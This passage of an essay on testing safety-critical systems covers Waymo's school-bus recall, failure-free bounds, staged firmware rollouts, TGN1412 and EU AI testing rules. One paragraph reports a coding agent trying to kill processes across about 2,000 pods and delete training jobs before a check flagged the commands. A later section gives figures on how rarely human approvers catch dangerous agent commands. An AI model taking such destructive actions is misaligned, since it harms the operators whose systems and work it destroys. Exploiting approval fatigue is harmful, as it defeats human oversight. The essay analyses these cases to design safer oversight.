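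But these simulations, like domain randomisation for robots, cover only what their developers thought to include. The 100 behaviours may not include silencing every alarm after a bad night, for example. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* recommends simulating lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and wrongly estimated meals. Simulating these faults is good practice, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

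Simulation can also extend the results of a small trial further than the evidence supports. Cobelli describes a one-day hospital study in which ten patients received insulin into the abdominal cavity, where it acts faster than under the skin. A simulation of 100 virtual patients then showed a similar benefit over four weeks. The agreement is encouraging, but the hospital study provided no evidence about the remaining 27 days, when the equipment might clog or a patient might fall ill.

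A further difficulty for the roadmap is that insulin is an unusually favourable case. Doctors have used it for a century, and researchers could measure the glucose flows that the model needed. A new antibody may act on the immune system in a way nobody has measured, so there may be no human data to fit a model to. Replacing animals there requires evidence that the new methods would have flagged drugs known to have harmed people.

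Even for insulin delivery, the evidence applies to a particular combination of patients, sensor, pump and algorithm. If a manufacturer changes the tube that carries insulin under the skin, the old simulations may still describe patients' metabolism correctly, but somebody has to measure how often the new tube blocks.

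## Automated driving: simulation, staged permission and evidence from the road

A faulty driverless car can injure pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars as well as its passengers, whereas a faulty insulin pump mainly endangers the patient, who has agreed to use it. Developers therefore test an *automated driving system*, the software and sensors that drive a car without a human driver, in simulation and on closed tracks before relying on it on public roads. Governments decide how much road use to permit and when to extend it.

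Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had years of road experience by 2025. That autumn its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and some did so after the company had corrected its software.

### What each kind of test can show

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In simulation, engineers can hide a child behind the bus, add fog and repeat the scene thousands of times overnight without putting anyone at risk. But they also decide how the simulated child and the other drivers behave.

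On a track, the car has to recognise a real bus through its own cameras and stop with its own brakes. This exposes errors that a simulated camera or brake would leave out. Engineers can pair track runs with simulated copies of the same scenes and use the differences to correct the simulated results, as robot developers do. However, they can stage only a limited number of scenes in a day, and the people taking part know what is about to happen.

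On public roads, cars encounter situations that nobody thought to stage, such as a bus with a broken light or a driver who overtakes a waiting car. Dangerous situations are rare, though, and engineers can't repeat them exactly.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the evidence must come from credible methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and that monitoring continues once the cars are in use.

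The regulation was not yet in force in November 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in its 1958 agreement on vehicle rules six months to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United States isn't a party to the agreement, so the regulation wouldn't apply to Waymo's taxis in Texas.

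The same UN body published guidelines on validating automated driving before the regulation. They set out five properties for judging whether a simulation tool is credible, shown here with examples for the school bus.

| Property | Example of a question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can the tool represent a bus extending its stop arm? |
| Accuracy | Does the simulated car stop close to where the real one stopped on the track? |
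| Correctness | Does the result change if the software computes in smaller time steps? |
| Usability | Could another trained engineer repeat the run with the same versions and data? |
| Fitness for purpose | Did the team check the tool on roads and buses like those in the city concerned? |

As in the FDA's method for medical models, a tool is credible only for a stated use.

The FIA, which represents motoring organisations around the world, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but described them as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

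### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has granted permission in three steps since 2018:

| Permit | Who controls the car | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver at the wheel, ready to take over | Earlier tests in controlled conditions like those on the intended roads, and $5 million of insurance or similar cover |
| Driverless testing | The driving system, with a remote operator in contact | A plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and notice to local authorities |
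| Deployment | The driving system | Test results, a recorder for crash data, and the company's certification that it considers the car safe for public use |

A taxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. In April 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a revision that would set minimum test distances at each stage, including 50,000 miles for cars.

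The department can withdraw permission too. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but let it continue testing with a driver. Staged permission lets a regulator send a company back a stage without ending its trials.

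In 2025 Texas had no comparable sequence of permits, and state law prevented cities from making their own rules for driverless cars.

### How a software release affected school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

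The feature was older and had not caused this behaviour before. Similarly, Knight Capital's abandoned trading function did no harm until somebody changed another part of the system.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's driverless cars have the August release |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first case that Waymo links to the fault |
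| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a correction without waiting for its next regular release |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction in stages on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering the correction it has already installed |

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter the school district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue.

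Those five don't prove that the correction failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November.

However, the August release doesn't seem to explain every violation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the first violations to the first week of classes in August, about a month before the earliest case Waymo linked to the fault. If some violations had another cause, even fixing this fault perfectly would not have stopped them.

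### The violations that followed

All the affected cars had the correction by 17 November, but FOX 7 Austin lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board, which studies accidents and recommends changes, describes the 12 January violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

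A Waymo car with nobody on board stopped correctly for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, an employee in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

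This failure differs from the one in Waymo's recall filing. The car requested help and received a wrong answer, rather than its software determining that it was blocking the bus. A simulation of the driving software would reveal that danger only if it included remote assistants who make mistakes.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had also tried to help, lending Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the exercise was to collect data on light patterns and conditions, so it may not have been meant to test the correction. A car park also lacks impatient traffic, which the software may have to account for when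 determining whether the car is in the way.

### The evidence for the correction

In its recall filing, Waymo says only that it installed the correction after "successful validation". It doesn't state how many simulated scenes its engineers ran, whether they tested on a track, or what result would have counted as a failure. On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for all its tests and simulations of the behaviour and the criteria it used to judge them. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

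The staged installation was too short to show whether the correction worked. The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. If a tenth of the Austin cars had run a useless correction for all 12 days of the installation, there would have been only about a 23% chance that any of them committed a violation.

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its performance had improved materially since the update. The Austin figures fit that claim but don't establish it. The district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks up to 20 November, and School Transportation News reports 24 by mid-January, so five came in the next eight weeks. If three of those weeks were school holidays, there is a 31% chance of five or fewer violations even if the risk per school week never changed.

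On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This finding is serious, but it doesn't prove that the correction did nothing, because the period after installation is much longer than the two months before it. Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read the filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

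Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a car has met *n* stopped buses and waited properly at every one. If its true probability of failing at each bus is *p*, and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% probability:

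(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A car that has stopped correctly for 100 school buses might still have a failure rate of up to 3%. Waymo's safety chief said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, a 3% failure rate would produce 60 violations a week. One hundred perfect stops in a car park would therefore be weak evidence that the correction was good enough.

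Waymo's eight months without a citation could be much better evidence. With 2,000 encounters a week for 25 school weeks, the cars would have encountered buses 50,000 times, which gives an upper bound of 0.006% on the violation rate if every violation leads to a citation. However, Austin has cameras on all its buses but other districts may not, and the first failure that Waymo traced to the August release led to no citation.

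California's proposed minimum of 50,000 miles also looks small by this measure. A car that covered that distance without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate as high as one in about 17,000 miles. The distance is enough to reveal frequent dangerous mistakes but not rare ones.

The bound also assumes that future encounters resemble past ones. A clean driving record, like CrowdStrike's four successful releases, gives no evidence about conditions it didn't include, such as a bus stopped just beyond a junction.

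### From 275 million miles to the evidence in 2026

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same bound to whole journeys in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, they would need to drive without a death for

3.00/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

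Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

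Fleets are now much larger. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, the total would have reached roughly 240 million by November 2026, or more if the fleet grew.

Under Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. The human fatality rate counts every death, whoever caused it, so the automated record must too. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Counting that death raises the upper bound on the fatality rate from 3.00/*n* to 4.74/*n*, and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

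Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they provide useful evidence sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size depends on how the researchers, most of whom work for Waymo, estimated the human rates.

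These results are good evidence about crashes in general, but they couldn't have revealed the school bus fault. None of the violations led to a collision, and crash statistics don't include a car that drives past a bus while a child is crossing unless it crashes.

Developers also use simulation to interpret individual crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

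The model may be accurate about braking, but it puts the human driver in the same situation, so the comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including at pick-up and drop-off times.

### Extending a trial from its own results

*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) addresses the problem of the enormous test distances needed to demonstrate safety. A regulator needs enough confidence to let a few cars operate for a short period, rather than proof on the first day that a fleet will be safe for its whole life. If that period passes without failure, the record can support a somewhat larger deployment.

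*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument about aircraft. Airbus's A320 family had completed more than 62 million flights, but test flights before certification might number only 1,000. Those tests can justify operating a small fleet for the first six months, and that experience can then justify operating a larger fleet for the next six.

The argument needs a starting confidence from somewhere other than the road. In a simple version, let *c* be the engineers' prior confidence that the car doesn't have a fault of the relevant kind. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability *q* in each trial. After *n* trials without failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next *m* is

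(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

Since nobody knows *q*, a cautious regulator uses the value that gives the worst result. That value is intermediate, because a failure would probably have happened already if *q* were large and would be unlikely in the next stage too if *q* were tiny. For large *n*, the result depends only on *c* and on how long the next stage is compared with the clean record.

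| Length of the next stage | Highest risk of any failure, with 90% prior confidence | With 50% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the clean record | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Equal to the clean record | 2.6% | 17% |
| Ten times the clean record | 7.3% | 40% |

With 90% prior confidence, a company whose cars have passed 10,000 bus encounters without failure therefore faces at most a 0.4% risk of a failure in the next 1,000. Over the next 100,000, the risk could be 7.3%. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. In this model, a fleet that grew fivefold after a year without failure would have up to a 6% risk of a failure in the next year.

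The prior confidence matters at least as much as the distance driven. It has to come from simulation, track tests and examination of the design, so simulated evidence is an important part of the argument, even though it isn't enough by itself to authorise a large fleet. The formula provides no guarantee if the engineers' prior confidence isn't justified, and an overconfident company will get reassuring results from it.

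Whether a 0.4% risk is low enough depends on how bad the failure would be, as in the permission rule for the valve update.

### What a software change does to old evidence

All these calculations assume the car stays the same. Suppose the company changes the software after 10,000 encounters without a failure, then observes another 1,000 without one. If the old record still counts in full, the risk in the next 10,000 encounters is at most 2.5%. If it doesn't count at all, the risk is at most 7.3%, even with the same prior confidence of 90% in the new version.

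Waymo's 100 million miles came from many versions of its software. The August release was in general use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the correction. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles, far short of 275 million.

Researchers have tried to reuse some earlier evidence after minor updates, since discarding all of it each time would be excessive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carries evidence across a change by assuming that the new version is an improvement. That assumption also needs evidence; Waymo presumably expected better predictions of other drivers' intentions to make its cars safer, but the change made them drive away from school buses too early.

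Even when the assumption is reasonable, old evidence has a limited effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a case where the software stays the same but the driving conditions become easier, with adverse scenarios making up 9% of driving instead of 14%. With 80% prior confidence and 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the company could be 84.4% confident in the car's safety without using any earlier evidence. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to only about 89.9%. The gain then levels off, because more driving in the old conditions can't remove the doubt about whether they are a good guide to the new ones.

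### People who never agreed to take part

Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long objected that road trials turn other people into test subjects without their consent. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, and a patient can withdraw from an insulin trial, but a child getting off a school bus can neither consent to a road trial nor withdraw from it. European Union rules require informed consent for some real-world tests of AI systems, but it is hard to see how a developer could obtain it from everyone on a street.

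Koopman has argued that before developers begin a road test, they should have to present evidence that it is safe, including evidence that the test driver can notice and correct the car's mistakes. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver at the wheel was looking at a phone.

Developers reply that ordinary driving also exposes people to risks they haven't accepted. Learner drivers, for example, practise on public roads without asking other road users. Developers also point out that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars will eventually prevent many of those deaths, delaying their introduction will also lead to deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated in *The Enemy of Good* that introducing the cars when they are slightly safer than people would usually save more lives over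 time than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

This is a good reason to allow road trials, but it doesn't justify every risk taken in them. A bad software release can affect 3,000 cars within weeks, whereas a learner's bad habit affects one. Developers can often reduce the risk without giving up the eventual benefit if they keep the cars away from a particular danger until they have dealt with it.

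The Austin school district asked for a restriction of this kind in a letter demanding that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to CBS News, the district said that Waymo refused.

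Waymo's best defence is its claim to CBS News that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. If so, stopping them for eight hours a day could send passengers to human drivers who pass buses more often. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received one in the first semester didn't receive a second, while Waymo had received 24. But this compares individual owners with a company that owns a whole fleet, so a fair comparison would use violations per school bus encounter for both.

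Waymo was better placed than anyone to count how often its cars encountered stopped buses, and publishing that count would have let the district check the claim. Until it published the count, Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops during the hours when children were boarding, though this would have made some journeys longer.

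## How to design a bounded trial, and when none is possible

Keeping driverless cars away from boarding children would limit the harm a fault could do. A *bounded trial* is any real action limited in advance, in the same way, so that even its worst outcome is tolerable. A *staged trial* is a series of increasingly large bounded trials, in which the results so far determine whether the next one can go ahead. Software companies' canary releases are staged trials.

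The water utility can't prove by simulation that its new firmware is safe for 1,000 valves, but it can install the firmware on one valve and see what happens. How much the engineers learn from this trial, and how much harm it can do, depends on decisions they make before they start.

### Which valves, and how much to risk

The valves beside the depot are the easiest to start with, because a technician can reach them in minutes. They may also be the newest and best maintained, in which case they are a poor guide to the rest.

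Suppose the town has 20 districts with 50 valves each, and hard water in one district makes the new firmware jam every valve there. If the utility tests the firmware on 111 valves from just three districts to save driving, it has a 15% chance of including the bad district. If it picks 111 valves at random from the whole town, it has a 99.8% chance of including at least one valve that will jam. A sensible compromise is to use an accessible valve for the first installation, when a total failure is most likely, and to choose the rest at random.

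The utility next decides how many valves it can risk losing in one stage. If a repair crew can dig up 12 valves in a day, a stage of ten is bounded, because the crew could repair all ten before most households ran into serious trouble. A stage of 100 isn't bounded in this strict sense, because the crew would need more than a week. The engineers can justify that stage only with evidence from the earlier ones.

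The cap has to account for the valve that would do the most harm if it stuck, not the average valve. One stuck valve on the hospital's main could do more harm than 50 on residential streets, so the utility should leave that valve until last or exclude it from the trial.

The program carrying out the trial also shouldn't be able to exceed the cap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which the company's coding agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. Limiting the agent's permissions to ten pods at a time would have kept the damage small even if the check had missed them.

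Isolation keeps a failure from spreading beyond the devices in the trial. The utility can pick valves that have a bypass pipe, avoid two on the same loop, and connect the trial valves to a separate control server. But a valve with a bypass may never be exposed to the full pressure that would reveal a fault, so isolation makes the trial less representative. The engineers can start with well-isolated valves and gradually add ordinary valves once the isolated ones have worked.

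### How long to wait, and when to stop

The *observation window*, the time allowed for harm to show before the next stage begins, has to be longer than the delay between the action and the harm plus the time needed to measure the harm. If the firmware drains a valve's battery in 30 days, the valve will still be working at the end of a two-day window. The engineers could wait a month, or they could measure the battery's charge and detect the drain of 3% a day within two days.

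Some valves move only once a week, so two days without problems may not include a single movement. The utility can get a month's worth of movements in an afternoon by ordering each trial valve to open and close several times, but it can't speed up rust or frost this way.

Before they see any results, the engineers should write down what will stop the release and what will let it expand. Once the results are in, people who want to complete the release can find a reason to discount almost any single failure, as the team assessing Columbia did with an alarming estimate.

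Stopping at the first failure can halt a harmless update, because valves also fail for reasons unrelated to the firmware. If 0.5% of valves would fail during the window anyway, a harmless update has a 43% chance of being stopped within the first 111 valves. If the engineers tolerated up to two failures in a stage of 100, the chance of stopping a harmless update in that stage would fall from 39% to 1.4%. However, an update that disables another 5% of valves would then pass the stage about 8% of the time, compared with 0.4% when stopping at the first failure.

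A better rule is to pause the release after the first failure and examine the valve. The release resumes only if a technician finds a cause unrelated to the firmware. This adds a day or two, which matters little unless the update is urgent.

The utility also needs a tested way to restore the old firmware. Sending it by radio won't work if the new firmware disables the radio, much as CrowdStrike's correction couldn't reach computers that kept crashing. A more dependable method would be a timer inside the valve that restores the old version unless the new one contacts the server within ten minutes. To test the timer, the engineers could install a deliberately broken version on a valve in the workshop and see whether the valve recovers.

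The controller should check the state of the network again before each stage, because the standby main may have closed since the last one. It should also confirm that the firmware file has not changed. If the engineers find a defect after 11 valves and correct it, the corrected version is a new update, and its trial should start again with one valve.

### What the stages save

Suppose the firmware has a defect that independently disables 5% of valves. Updating every valve at once would disable 50 of them on average. The utility instead updates 1, 10, 100 and then 889 valves, and halts after any stage in which a valve fails. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that every failure shows within the window and that valves fail for no other reason.

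If the defect disables a share *p* of valves, the chance of seeing no failure in the first *N* is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A stage of *n* valves that begins only if the first *N* valves all work therefore adds *np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ to the expected losses.

| Valves in the stage | Chance that the stage begins | Expected losses in the stage | Chance of having seen a failure by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.05 | 5% |
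| 10 | 95% | 0.48 | 43% |
| 100 | 57% | 2.84 | 99.7% |
| 889 | 0.3% | 0.15 | Nearly 100% |

The expected losses total about 3.5 valves instead of 50. Most of them come from the third stage, because there is a more than 50% chance that the first 11 valves all work and the utility goes on to update 100 more. Inserting a stage of 30 before the 100 would reduce the expected losses to about 2.0 valves but would require one more window. Updating the valves one at a time would reduce them to about one, but with a three-day window the job could take more than eight years if nothing went wrong.

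The number of valves that staging saves depends on how common the defect is. If the defect disables 1% of valves, the last stage begins a third of the time, and the expected losses are 3.9 valves instead of 10. If it disables 0.1%, the last stage begins 89% of the time and staging saves almost nothing. These four stages keep the expected losses below 4.2 valves however common the defect is, so staging saves the most valves when the defect would do the most damage.

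Even if none of the 111 valves fails, the 3/*n* bound still allows for a defect that would disable 2.7% of valves, or about 24 of the remaining 889.

### Defects that get past the stages

The calculation assumes that failures appear promptly, and even a small delay removes much of the benefit of staging. With a window of one day, the utility starts the last stage three days after the first. If the defect takes five days to disable a valve, all 1,000 valves have the new firmware before anyone sees a failure, and the utility loses 50 on average, the same as without staging.

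A variable delay is almost as bad. If the delay is random with an average of ten days, the last stage begins 56% of the time instead of 0.3%, and expected losses rise from 3.5 valves to about 30.

The calculation also fails when the valves share a cause of failure, because it assumes that each valve is a separate chance to discover the defect. If the firmware fails only in frost, testing 111 valves in July cannot reveal the defect, however randomly the engineers choose them, and all 1,000 might fail on the same night in January. The engineers could chill a few valves in the workshop, or leave part of the town on the old firmware until the first cold spell has passed.

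Other defects appear only at scale. The new firmware might make every valve contact the control server at midnight. If the server can handle 500 connections at once, it works with 111 updated valves and fails with 1,000. No individual valve is faulty, so inspecting the first 111 more closely wouldn't help. The engineers would have to measure something that grows with the number of valves, such as server load, and work out what it would be at full scale. They could also add stages of 250 and 500 valves, because the jump from 111 to 1,000 multiplies the load by nine.

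### Six volunteers in just over an hour

A trial can be small and still be badly bounded. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, the antibody that monkeys had tolerated. It stimulates T cells, a central part of the immune system. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later treated the volunteers, describes the trial in detail.

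Six of the men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated. With eight participants and a low dose, the trial looked cautious.

The first infusion began at 8 a.m. and the others followed at ten-minute intervals, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first. The table compares these times with the timing of the reaction.

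| Event | Time after a man's own infusion |
|---|---|
| Severe headache, in five of the six | 50 to 90 minutes |
| Muscle pain in the lower back, in all six | 57 to 95 minutes |
| Fall in blood pressure, in all six | 3.5 to 4.7 hours |
| Critical illness, with lung injury and kidney failure | 12 to 16 hours |

Staff had already given at least five of the eight infusions when the first headache began, even if it was the first man infused who had it. A headache alone might not have made them stop. Nobody's blood pressure fell until more than two hours after all six men had received the drug. With five hours between volunteers, the danger would have become clear while only one man had the drug in his body.

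The measurements were slow too. As the protocol specified, an outside laboratory analysed the men's blood eight hours after the infusions, so the doctors didn't have the results while the reaction was developing. The recovery arrangements were better. The trial unit was at a hospital with an intensive care unit, and all six men survived, although two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

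An official inquiry led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations. It concluded that the volunteers should have received the drug one at a time, with an appropriate period of observation between doses, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007). Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control describes its investigation as pivotal to new European rules for first trials in humans. The European Medicines Agency's guidance, issued in 2007 and revised in 2017, recommends giving the first dose to a single person and waiting long enough to see any reaction before treating the next.

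For this precaution to work, the trial's designers must make sure that the first person observed receives the drug. If staff assign the placebo at random to two of eight volunteers, there is a one in four chance that the first person gets no drug, and the wait that follows would then provide no evidence.

Treating one person first reliably protects the other volunteers only from reactions that most people would have, such as the reaction to TGN1412, which harmed everyone who received it. A drug that seriously harms one person in ten would leave the first volunteer unhurt 90% of the time, so the later volunteers' doses also need to be spaced out.

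Better laboratory tests can reduce the danger before anyone receives a dose. The institute's early blood tests did not reproduce the reaction, but Mayor reported in *Researchers refine in vitro test that will reduce the risk* that its researchers had since developed a test that could have predicted it. Such tests are difficult to set up, and the researchers developed this one after learning from the accident what to look for.

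### Trials of AI systems under European law

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act lets developers test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. It limits how long a test may last, requires informed consent from the people involved, and requires that the system's outputs can be reversed and disregarded. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these rules start to apply.

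The article originally covered only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including those on medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply.

The Omnibus also added Article 60a for a second group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. Each member state can decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. A state that allows them must adopt a framework, notify the European Commission before using it, and require the developer to agree on a testing plan with the authorities. The framework must also apply some of Article 60's conditions.

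The requirement for reversible outputs suits systems that give advice. If an experimental program ranks job applicants, a recruiter can ignore the ranking and read the applications again. But reversing an output doesn't always reverse its effects. Once the employer has hired someone else, a corrected ranking is of little use to an applicant the program wrongly rejected. To keep the effects reversible too, the employer would have to delay its hiring decision until a person had checked the ranking.

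The requirement is much harder to meet when the output is a physical action. A doctor can disregard a recommended insulin dose, but nobody can reverse a dose that a pump has delivered. A developer could first run the new algorithm alongside the existing treatment, recording its doses without delivering them. That would show whether the doses were plausible, but not how patients' glucose would respond to them.

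### What a person's approval adds

Many systems ask a person to approve an action before taking it, usually by showing a preview. The approver can catch a mistake that appears in the preview, such as an unexpected deletion, but someone who sees only the preview can't tell if it is wrong about the real system. Approval is most useful when the person knows something the software doesn't, such as that a repair crew is about to close the standby main.

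People who are asked to approve command after command also stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. People may find it easier to judge a plan against what they want than to judge an isolated command, or they may have more opinions about plans.

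Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

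Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that it had allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total blocked to 943 (89.6%).

Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. If nobody rejects a safe command, requiring approval from people as attentive as these testers lowers the risk to about 0.87%. The hypothetical simulator that caught 80% of harmful valve updates lowered the same risk to 0.2%. When an action's possible loss is thousands of times its benefit, such approval barely changes whether the action is worth taking.

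Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers worked in a test environment where nothing they cared about was at stake. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own company's database. The comparison also omits how many safe commands auto mode blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The results are a good reason to ask people for approval less often and show them more information each time. The utility's manager could approve each of the four stages instead of each of the 1,000 installations. Each request could include the results of the previous stage, the time of the last network check, the worst outcome the engineers expect and the date somebody last tested the recovery timer. The manager could then refuse for reasons that a list of addresses wouldn't show.

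### When the first real attempt is the whole action

Some actions can't be tried on a small scale. A company can't test a Moon landing by landing a tenth of the spacecraft, and publishing a secret in just one newspaper still reveals it to the public.

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. In its analysis of the failure, ispace (2023) reported that the lander slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, but about five kilometres too high. Its software had estimated its altitude as zero. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

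The error began when the lander crossed the rim of a crater and the ground below it dropped by about three kilometres. As Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129*, the laser rangefinder measured the change correctly. But the measurement differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed margin, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. The engineers had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed.

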